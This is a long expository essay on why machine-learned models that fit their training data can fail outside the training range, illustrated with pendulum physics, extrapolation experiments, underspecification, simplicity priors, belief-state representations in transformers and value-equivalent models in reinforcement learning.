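# How learned models behave outside their training conditions, and whether they capture the process behind their data

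## Training data, the true process, and the range in which a model holds

Machine learning builds a model of something from examples of it. The examples may come from planets moving under gravity, from people playing chess or writing text, or from a computer simulation. The data-generating process, or true process for short, is whatever produced the examples. It includes what would have happened under conditions nobody recorded. The examples cover only some conditions, and the training regime is the range of inputs, situations and tasks they cover.

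A model can be almost perfect inside its training range and badly wrong outside it. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) treats this as normal for modern learning systems, which can fail even in simple settings once a parameter leaves the training range. The true process, by contrast, obeys the same constraints everywhere. A constraint is a relation that everything the process produces must satisfy, such as a force law or the rules of a game. A network may have learned only some of these constraints, and its accuracy inside the training range is a poor guide to which ones it has learned.

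### What training asks of a network

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. In the simplest case the true process gives an output y = f(x) plus some noise, and the learner has N examples of inputs and outputs. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, write the usual objective for a network h with weights θ as

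(1/N) Σ (h_θ(x_i) − y_i)²,

the average squared error on the sample. Training computes how this average would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Language models use a different measure of error, which penalises giving low probability to the word that actually came next, but it is still an average over examples.

Ideally, training would reduce the expected error over all the inputs the model will receive. The average error on the training data estimates this only if those inputs arrive with the same frequencies as the training inputs. An input that never occurs in the training data contributes nothing to the average, so the network can be wrong on it by any amount without affecting the average. Engineers normally hold back part of the data as a test, which catches a network that has merely memorised its examples.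 But test data from the same source cover the same range, so they leave the same inputs unchecked.

Data that follow the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A change in proportions alone, such as more large values and fewer small ones, makes a distribution different, although the serious failures tend to occur where the training data had no examples. Applying the label requires knowing what the training data were, which developers of commercial video generators often do not disclose. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) test such generators on clips of accidents and state that they use "out-of-distribution" to mean departures from everyday routine. This is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess about the training data.

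### The pendulum

School physics gives the time a pendulum takes to swing across and back as T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The size of the swing does not appear. The formula comes from the pendulum's equation of motion,

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

by putting θ in place of sin θ, which is nearly correct when the angle θ is small. Without that step the period is

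T = 4√(L/g) ∫₀^{π/2} dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with k = sin(θ₀/2),

where θ₀ is the amplitude, the angle from the vertical at which the bob starts. The table gives the results for a pendulum one metre long. Its third column adds the first correction for amplitude, a factor of 1 + θ₀²/16 that Bernoulli found in 1749.

| Amplitude | School formula | With Bernoulli's correction | Exact period | Exact period exceeds school formula by |
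|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 2.010 s | 0.2% |
| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.144 s | 2.153 s | 7% |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.315 s | 2.368 s | 18% |
| 150° | 2.006 s | 2.865 s | 3.535 s | 76% |

(As a share of the true period, the school formula's error at 90 degrees is 15.3%.)

If someone times this pendulum at amplitudes up to 10 degrees and fits a model to the results, a model that always predicts two seconds fits very well. The period varies by only about 0.004 seconds over that range, while Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum oscillating*, put the error of a hand-held stopwatch at around 0.2 seconds. The fitting was sound, and the model is accurate enough for nearly any use within 10 degrees, but that accuracy is no evidence about a swing of 90 degrees. An electronic timer would reveal that the period grows slightly with amplitude, which might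 lead the modeller to Bernoulli's correction. That formula stays accurate to much larger amplitudes, but it underestimates the period by 19% at 150 degrees.

Neural networks behave in much the same way. In *Extrapolation and learning equations*, Martius and Lampert (2016) trained networks to predict how fast a pendulum's angle and angular velocity change, given their current values. The 1,000 slightly noisy training examples had both quantities between −2 and 2 (for the angle, about 115 degrees either side of the vertical). An ordinary network had a typical error of 0.014 on new examples from that range, close to the noise level of 0.010. Its error outside the training range was 0.150 when the test extended to ±3, and 0.364 when it extended to ±4. Their own design, which could build formulas out of sines, cosines and products and favoured short ones, recovered the sine law. Its errors on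 the same three tests were 0.010, 0.012 and 0.016.

That success depended on the network being able to express the operations in the true equations. In a further test, the pendulum hung from a moving cart, and the equations contained a division, which the formula-building network could not express. Within the training range, its error was about the same as the ordinary network's (0.0103 and 0.0101). Far outside that range, both failed, with errors of 0.180 and 0.195. A low error inside the range therefore did not show whether a network had found the law.

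### Valid in a context, or comprehensive

The school formula for a pendulum is a model valid in a context, meaning that its predictions are good enough within a stated range of conditions and uses, but not necessarily outside it. It is excellent for old astronomical clocks, whose pendulums swing less than 1.5 degrees according to Lima and Arun. The full equation of motion is a more comprehensive model. It captures the constraint that produces the swings, namely that the restoring force depends on the sine of the angle, so it keeps working when conditions change.

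The equation of motion can also answer different questions about the pendulum, which is separate from holding across a wide range of conditions. *Simple and accurate nonlinear pendulum motion for the full range of amplitudes* (Chachiyo, 2025) gives a short formula for the period that is never more than 0.17% off at any amplitude. The formula covers a very wide range of conditions, but it gives only the period. Predicting what happens when someone pushes the bob in mid-swing requires the equation of motion.

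Comprehensiveness is a matter of degree, and even the pendulum equation has limits. It assumes a rigid, weightless rod and no air. On a flexible cord released from above 90 degrees, the bob soon leaves its circular path, and air drag visibly shifted earlier measurements at amplitudes above 35 degrees. Lima and Arun got close agreement with theory only after choosing a heavy lead cylinder and a cotton thread (nylon stretched too much), in effect building a pendulum to suit the equation. The equation follows from Newton's mechanics, which covers planets and tides as well as pendulums, whereas Kepler's laws describe only orbits. Newton's mechanics itself fails for objects moving near the speed of light and for the parts of atoms. A model can be more comprehensive than another, or comprehensive enough for some set of conditions and questions, but no known model is comprehensive without qualification.

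The term "world model" does not refer to any particular point on this scale. Researchers usually trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions in them. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers now apply the name to models of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also finds no consensus, and distinguishes a sense centred on understanding the present situation from one centred on predicting the next. Two narrower meanings matter most for judging experiments, and each needs its own evidence. A network may represent an environment's state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen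 next, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard, or it may have learned how states change.

### Fit for a purpose, or true

Zhu adds that a model need capture only the properties of a system that matter for its intended use. Philosophers of science have developed this idea in detail. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that models should be tested for whether they are adequate for a purpose. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck, but it is adequate for a type of use only if the purpose is very likely to be achieved across uses of that type. Her example is a storm surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters, their method and the circumstances, among them a climate like today's.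 If any of these changes, whether the model is adequate may change too.

On this view, accuracy about the target is only part of what makes a model good, and a model can even succeed because its errors cancel. This matters outside the training conditions, where those errors may no longer cancel. Parker is therefore cautious about indirect tests. A model that correctly predicts how other materials spread over flat ground has only weak support for predicting how radioactive material would spread from a reactor in hilly country. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes similar caution among climate scientists, who gave less weight to some models in a recent international collection, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

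Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose is harder when nobody can list the purposes beforehand. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this objection for processed scientific data, using a case from microbiome research in which different people generate and use the data. The same difficulty arises for general-purpose neural networks. Parker's view can partly accommodate it, since she accepts that accurate representation can itself be a purpose and that high-fidelity models serve many purposes well. But then the main question is again whether the model is true, or nearly so.

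Scientific realists take a theory's success as evidence that it is at least close to the truth. Their best-known argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* traces to a remark of Hilary Putnam's, is that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replies that this success is no miracle, because scientists discard theories that fail and so only successful ones survive, much as only well-adapted organisms do. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* points out that a theory can fit everything observable without being true.

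Van Fraassen's answer is very strong for trained networks inside the training regime. Training selects for low error on the sample, so low error there needs no further explanation. The answer is much weaker outside that regime, where nothing selected for success. Many realists reason similarly about science and give most credit to novel predictions, those that the theory was not made to fit.

How strongly even novel success supports a model depends on how common true models are among the candidates. The encyclopedia compares this to a medical test that never misses a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a hundred has the disease, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill. Likewise, if wrong models vastly outnumber right ones, and a fair share of the wrong ones would pass a given test, passing it shows little. Scientists have also given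 up many theories that were once successful, which is another reason for caution. Realists commonly respond by believing only the parts of a theory that were needed to produce its novel predictions. This selective version of realism is the most useful one for learned models. If a network trained on small pendulum swings predicts the correct periods at 90 degrees, that is good evidence that it has learned something equivalent to the sine law, but no evidence about whether it has air drag right.

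### Three ways of leaving the training regime

How much a model's success outside its training conditions proves depends on what was new about those conditions, which the label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) doesn't specify. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by acting and receiving rewards. Researchers in that field often call a method robust to OOD conditions after testing it on only one or a few kinds of change.

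The simplest case of a model operating outside its training conditions is an input value beyond the range it was trained on, such as a wider swing or a faster ball. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses "out-of-distribution" mainly in this sense. Experimenters can create this case by withholding training data. In a standard test problem where one input runs from 0 to 1, Claes and colleagues removed every training example in which that input was above 0.75, then tested on the full range.

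A model can also be given new combinations of familiar factors. In an example from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), someone who has seen red squares and blue circles has already seen both the colour and the shape of a red circle. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines this case precisely as one where training and test data share no combination of the relevant factors, while the rules that turn factors into data stay the same. A model can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on a new combination. Suppose the training data contains one-metre pendulums with tiny amplitudes (period 2.01 seconds) and 25-centimetre pendulums with amplitudes of 90 degrees (1.18 seconds). A model that uses only length fits both groups perfectly, but for a one-metre pendulum with an amplitude of 90 degrees it predicts 2.01 seconds instead of the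 correct 2.37.

*AnyGoal* (2026) states the general point that two mechanisms can match on every transition in the training data but differ on a new combination of inputs. Predicting the new case correctly requires knowing more about the system's structure. For the pendulum, it would be enough to know that the period is a function of length multiplied by a function of amplitude, and to know the function of length. *AnyGoal* relies on a different kind of structure, in which each part of a system depends on only a few of the inputs, so a new overall situation may contain nothing new for any single part.

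Finally, the process itself may change. A pendulum of the same length and amplitude takes about two and a half times as long to swing on the Moon as on Earth. A network that receives only length and amplitude, and was trained only on data from Earth, gives wrong answers on the Moon even though its inputs are familiar. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish this from poor coverage, where a program may do badly in situations its data barely included although its surroundings work as before. More data from those surroundings would help with poor coverage, but more of the old data will not help if the surroundings have changed. In their experiments with three learning algorithms in a small grid world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, so robustness to one change did not imply robustness to the others.

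Whether a change counts as a new value or a new process depends partly on the model. The school formula includes g, so lunar gravity is only a new value for it, and given that value it predicts the right period on the Moon for small swings. The network with two inputs has no input for gravity, so for that model the change in gravity is a change in the process.

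## Why data from one range leave behaviour outside it undetermined

More precise timing would rule out a constant period for the pendulum, but other wrong models would still fit the small swings. For any limited training range, infinitely many processes match the true one arbitrarily closely inside the range and differ from it by any amount outside. One way to construct such a process is to keep the true one up to the boundary b and add a term r(x − b) beyond it.

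### How much the data inside the range can decide

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give this idea a precise form. Let P₁ and P₂ be two functions from inputs to outputs, and let W be the training window, the range of inputs that the training examples cover. The two functions are observationally equivalent on W, within a tolerance ε, if

√( E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ) ≤ ε,

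where E is the average over inputs that arrive with the same frequencies as in training. The left-hand side is a typical gap between the functions. Inputs outside W have no effect on it.

Suppose that one of the two functions produced n examples, and that each output carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes the examples and names P₁ or P₂. Proposition 1 of the paper states that no test can guarantee a correct answer with probability above

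Φ( √n · ε / (2σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The guarantee has to hold whichever function is the true one, since a rule that always names P₁ is right every time if P₁ is true and never otherwise. Choosing the model with the lower training error is a test in this sense. So is cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest.

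The proof treats the n outputs as one point in n-dimensional space. Each function predicts a centre, and noise scatters the actual outputs around the true function's centre. The two centres are about √n · ε apart. The best rule picks the function whose centre is nearer to the point, and it fails when noise moves the point more than halfway towards the wrong centre, which gives the formula.

With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the ceiling for a hundred examples is Φ(0.5), or about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It rises to 94% with a thousand examples and to Φ(5), or almost 100%, with 10,000. The pendulum is a harder case. If the amplitudes are spread evenly up to 10 degrees, the typical gap between a constant period and the true one is 0.0017 seconds. With a stopwatch error of 0.2 seconds, the ceiling reaches 69% only after about 14,000 timings of single swings. If two functions agree exactly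 on W, ε is zero and the ceiling stays at 50% regardless of how much data is collected there.

Enough data can therefore distinguish any fixed pair of models with a gap between them. Wrong models can still fit large datasets, partly because some are much closer to the true model than others. The 10,000 examples that rule out a rival at a distance of 0.01 are nearly useless against one at a distance of 0.0001, where the best possible test picks the right model at most 52% of the time. Ordinary training is also much weaker than that test, which compares two named candidates. A network starts with no such list, and its training stops at some small remaining error. If this error is about as large as the gap between two candidates, the fit gives no reason to prefer either.

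Standard methods can choose the wrong model even from a short list of candidates. Aguilar and colleagues generated data from a sine function and fitted four models to them: one built from sines and cosines, two polynomials of degrees 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the sine model in 244 of 300 runs (81.3%) and one of the two polynomials in the other 56. Proposition 1 places no useful limit on this experiment, because the data were in principle good enough to identify the sine. Aguilar and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting by the polynomials.

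### Data just past the boundary

When Aguilar and colleagues instead scored the four models on a thin strip of data just outside the training range, they chose the sine model in all 300 runs.

Functions that nearly coincide inside the window may separate quickly outside it. Suppose the gap between two such functions at a distance u past the boundary is at least r·u. Over a strip of width δ with evenly spread inputs, the average squared gap is then at least r²δ²/3, and the typical gap is at least rδ/√3. A strip of width √3·ε/r is therefore enough to make the typical gap as large as the tolerance ε. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, this width is 0.017. A strip 0.1 wide has a typical gap of about 0.058, and 100 measurements there, with the same noise of 0.1, identify the right function with a probability of 99.8%. The same number of measurements inside the window could guarantee a probability of no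 more than 69%.

Data from a strip just beyond the training range can eliminate some candidate processes. A modeller can create such a strip by holding back the outermost part of the existing data from training. Processes that give the same results throughout the strip and diverge further out remain indistinguishable, so the same problem recurs beyond the strip's outer edge. Training on data from several different environments can also eliminate candidates.

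### Equal fit inside, different behaviour outside

The paper's main demonstration compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

Between −π and π, the polynomial typically differs from the sine by 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's typical size. At 3π, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on noise-free values from −π to π and tested them from π to 3π. Some networks received x itself, and others received the pair (sin x, cos x). The table compares their errors with those of two other methods, SINDy and TimesFM. SINDy fits a short formula, here a polynomial in x. TimesFM is a large network already trained on many time series, and it continued the curve without further training. Errors are percentages of the average size of the correct values, so predicting zero everywhere would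 give an error of 100%.

| Method | Source of the data | Input | Error inside | Outside, compared with the sine | Outside, compared with the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | sine | x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network | sine | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Network | polynomial | x | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| SINDy | sine | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| SINDy | polynomial | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |
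| TimesFM | sine | x | – | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | polynomial | x | – | 9.5% | 99.8% |

The two networks trained on the sine had the same error inside the training window, but outside it their errors differed by a factor of about 520. One network took the pair (sin x, cos x) as input, which gives the position of a point on a circle. Every x between π and 3π falls on the same point as some x in the training window, so this network's test inputs all lay within the range it was trained on.

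The factor of 520 overstates this success, because one of the two inputs was already the correct answer. The experiment shows how much that information helps, but not that a network could discover it. The rows for data from the polynomial show that a network given only x behaved almost identically outside the window whichever function had produced its data. TimesFM did much better than that network on the sine, but it also continued the polynomial's data as a sine wave, so its low error on the sine was no evidence that it had identified the process from its data.

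Building sines into a network does not guarantee that it will continue a periodic function correctly beyond its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a test on sin(x² + y²), which repeats at regular steps of x² + y². Networks whose units compute sines reached training errors roughly 6 to 120 times lower than an ordinary network's. At distances from the origin that the training data did not cover, their errors were still 1.10 to 1.31, against 2.33 for the ordinary network. All of these errors are large for a function that stays between −1 and 1, and the network that fitted the training data best was among the worst at those distances.

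Aguilar and colleagues also studied the power law x² and the exponential 4^(x−1). The two are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they give 100 and 262,144. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, while an exponential is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The researchers fitted a straight line on each type of graph to noisy data from x = 1 to 2 and extended it to x = 10. When the type of graph matched the function behind the data, the error was 3.2% for the power law and 12.8% for the exponential. When it didn't, the error was over 9,999% on the power law's data and 99.8% on the exponential's.

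This pair is a weaker example of undetermined behaviour, because the noise (0.2) was hardly larger than the typical gap between the functions (about 0.19). The best test would need only about 25 measurements to tell them apart correctly 99% of the time. The wrong lines also fitted about three times worse inside the window. The network result is more useful, because it shows that the right representation helps only if the model also extends it correctly. A network given the power law's data on logarithmic scales only had to continue a straight line, but its error outside the window was still 83.3%.

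### Planets, genes and hospital slides

Aguilar and colleagues found a similar pattern in astronomical data. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and the relation is a straight line in the logarithms of these quantities. The researchers fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance and tested them on 481 planets farther out. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and recovered exponents of 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for mass, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. A network trained on the untransformed quantities had an error of 6.9% within the training distance and 79.0% beyond it. A network trained on the logarithms had an error of 4.4% within that distance, about the same as the straight line's, but 60.9% beyond it.

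In a simulated chemical reaction, a least-squares fit given the correct product terms recovered the equations exactly. A network given the same terms had an error of 16.9% outside the training range, compared with 24.4% for a network without them.

In one biological test, a model had to classify short stretches of DNA as coding for a protein or not. A standard network trained on yeast did worse than chance on the tuberculosis bacterium, whose DNA has a very different chemical composition. Its probability of scoring a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one was about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding features of the genetic code, such as its repeating three-letter pattern, raised this probability to 0.75, and it was between 0.84 and 0.96 on four other organisms.

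The medical test complicates this account. An image classifier was trained to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. On new slides from those hospitals, the chance that it scored a random tumour image above a random normal one was 0.998, but at another hospital, with a different staining procedure, it was only 0.754. A correction based on the physics of how dyes absorb light raised this to 0.984. But rescaling the colours of each image to a common average and spread, with no model of the dyes, did equally well (0.987). The classifier needed a correction that removed the difference between hospitals, but the correction did not have to describe the cause of that difference accurately.

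An assumption that is only slightly wrong can also fit the training data better than the right one. In a test with functions that repeat in two variables, Aguilar and colleagues gave networks sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. The average error was 0.004 inside the training range and 0.258 outside it. With the correct frequency, it was 0.008 both inside and outside. In a related test with four interacting variables, supplying the correct sines and cosines for only one, two or three of them gave larger errors outside the training range than supplying none.

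### Older results on the same problem

The best-known theorem about the need for assumptions in learning is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for problems with two possible labels. Averaged over all such problems, every learner is right on 50% of the examples it has not seen. Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and the training data give the labels of five. The other three inputs can be labelled in eight ways, all consistent with the data. Any prediction for one of these three inputs is right in four of those eight ways.

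The vast majority of problems in the average have no pattern at all, so the theorem matters little to anyone who assumes that similar inputs usually have similar outputs. Aguilar and colleagues argue that their own result still holds under such assumptions. The sine and its polynomial are both smooth and have short formulas, yet they give different values outside the window. Assuming smoothness doesn't help to choose between them far from the data, because it mainly constrains values nearby. A stronger assumption, such as that the function repeats, would decide between them, but it would have to come from outside the training window.

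A different line of work tries to limit how much worse a model can become under new conditions. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider a classifier h that learns from a source domain, such as the e-mails of existing users of a spam filter, and then works in a target domain, such as the e-mails of a new user. They prove that

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

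where error_S and error_T are the classifier's error rates in the source and the target. (A further term appears when d comes from a limited sample.)

Any two classifiers that the learner could have chosen disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all such pairs. Estimating it requires examples from both domains but not their correct labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single available classifier achieves. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 10%.

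Observationally equivalent models make this bound useless. If two available classifiers always agree in the source and always disagree in the target, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. This is likely to happen when a flexible network leaves its training range. The bound also depends on λ, which cannot be measured without labels from the target. λ is large when the process itself has changed. For example, no rule based only on a pendulum's length and amplitude can be right both on Earth and on the Moon. The theorem is most useful when the domains overlap, the choice of models is narrow and there is good reason to think that one rule fits both.

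In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) also give evidence from practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. They begin with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. With β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day, the growth rate is 0.3 per day, and about 3% of the population is infected at the peak. With β = 0.35 per day and D = 20 days, the growth rate is the same but the peak is about 58%. In their simulations, models with identical early fits predicted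 peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started. The data came from the same equations that were being fitted, so knowing the correct form of the equations was not enough to predict the peak from early data.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar effect. Their performance differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard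 test.

This scatter distinguishes underspecification from failures caused by a misleading cue in the training data. Some skin-cancer classifiers, for instance, relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Because using that cue lowers the error on the training data, every copy should learn it and fail in much the same way. When copies with equal test scores fail differently, the data are not enough to choose between them.

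### Does a preference for simplicity settle it?

One could object that most of the rival processes are absurd. Nobody expects a pendulum to obey one law for swings up to 10 degrees and an unrelated law for larger swings, and a learner biased towards simple explanations would reject such a combination.

Goldblum and colleagues develop this objection using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Almost all conceivable datasets are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can produce them, but real datasets are highly compressible. The researchers also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and that even untrained networks of the same type had some preference for them. If the world and the networks both favour simplicity, one kind of learner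 can succeed on many different problems. (Which functions networks prefer in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

Ray Solomonoff proposed an older theoretical form of this idea in 1964. His method predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it, giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes a qualitative similarity between this method and learning in deep networks, and cites an argument by Lattimore and Hutter that such weights provide a "free lunch" after all.

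The main reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but in a language with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter. Neth connects this to Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler only to someone whose language has a basic word for it.

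Defenders of Solomonoff's method point out that switching languages changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, answers that this amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of languages. For a given dataset, the choice of language can therefore determine which explanation counts as simpler. Predictions based on different languages do converge as the data grow without limit, but Neth objects that Solomonoff's method cannot be computed and that the approximations a computer can run do not always converge. Convergence in the limit is also of little use when a model leaves its training range after a finite number of examples.

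No computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable method that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, we can build a string by always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this string, but the method never learns to predict it.

A preference for simplicity still rightly counts against a law that changes for no reason at the edge of the training data, because such a law takes longer to state in any language that scientists would actually use. The choice of language matters more when both candidate laws are short. In the Taylor experiment, sin(x) is the simplest description of the data if formulas may contain sines. If they may contain only sums and products, the polynomial is simpler, because it has five terms and the sine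 has infinitely many.

Simplicity helps least when the candidates differ only in their constants. The two epidemics follow the same equations with different values of β and D, and a wave whose frequency is 10% too low is no more complicated than the correct one. To choose between such candidates, a modeller needs data that distinguish them or independent knowledge of the constants, such as clinical measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

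## Why a task needs only part of the truth about its environment

Early in the epidemic from the previous section, a forecaster who needs only next week's case count can get both the infection rate and the infectious period wrong without making the forecast worse, as long as together they give the right growth rate. Similarly, training pushes a neural network to distinguish two situations only if confusing them would raise its average error, however much they differ in the true process. The network may still keep distinctions it doesn't need, so the training objective sets only the minimum it has to distinguish. That minimum depends on what the network has to output and which situations occur in training.

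### Histories with the same future

Suppose a program reads a sequence of symbols and, at every step, has to give probabilities for the next one based on its history, the symbols it has read so far. Two histories can share one internal state if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. Otherwise a perfect predictor has to use different states for them, even if the probabilities for the next symbol are the same, because some later prediction will depend on the difference.

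Shai, Marzen and colleagues illustrate this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, producing sequences such as 011010011. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can tell that the next digit is the random one. After "10", there are two equally likely possibilities: either the 0 was random and another 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and a 1 comes next. The chance of a 0 is therefore 50% after both histories. But if a 0 comes next, the histories become "010" and "100", and the digit after "010" must be 0, while the digit after "100" must be 1. An observer who treated the two original histories as the same would get this later prediction wrong.

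The histories "010" and "011", however, can share a state. They differ only in the random digit, which has no effect on anything that follows, so a perfect predictor does not need to store it.

The general rule for keeping track of such a process uses a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state the process might be in. When symbol x arrives, the list becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. The example process has three hidden states, according to which digit is due. An observer of it can pass through seven different lists of probabilities, or belief states, so perfect prediction takes more internal states than the process itself has.

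Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol of several such processes. One process has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers then fitted a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. This probe, a linear regression from 64 activations to the correct belief state, reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression had not imposed the fractal on arbitrary data.

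An experiment with a second process tested whether the networks kept distinctions that are not needed to predict the next symbol. The process repeatedly emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give identical probabilities for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal representations closely tracked distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but tracked differences in next-digit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The probe had to use activations from all the layers together because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

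These processes had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols, and the study did not intervene on the activations to check that the network uses them to predict. Even a perfect result of this kind would not identify the process that produces the symbols, because infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities. The data do determine which histories give different probabilities for later symbols.

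In a board game with no hidden information, the position determines which moves can follow, so a perfect predictor of moves has to track the position. Real networks can fall short of this. Researchers have found that networks trained on Othello tend to group together boards that have the same legal next moves.

### Value equivalence

An agent that acts may need even less than a predictor, because many things that it could predict have no bearing on its reward. In reinforcement learning, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows π, with later rewards counting for less. One way to compute values is to start from any guess v and repeatedly apply the Bellman update,

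(𝒯_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

where A is the action that π chooses in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below one. The environment enters this formula only through the reward and through the average of v over possible next states.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) bases a definition on the fact that a task needs only part of the truth about its environment. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if both give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. The model does not have to predict the right next state.

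Suppose a robot goes through a door that leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and that X is worth 10 and Y is worth nothing. A model in which the door always leads to a third room, Z, is value equivalent if Z is worth 5, because the average value is right even though the robot never enters Z. If a new task makes Z worthless and leaves the other rooms as they were, the model gives the door a value of 0 when the correct value is still 5.

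Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much freedom remains when the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities have at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

free dimensions. For ten states and two actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. Two suitable policies and five functions leave at most 100 of them free, and ten functions leave none. If the candidates include the true model, it is then the only one left. An agent with enough different tasks would therefore need the whole truth about its states and actions, an idea that theorems on broad competence develop further.

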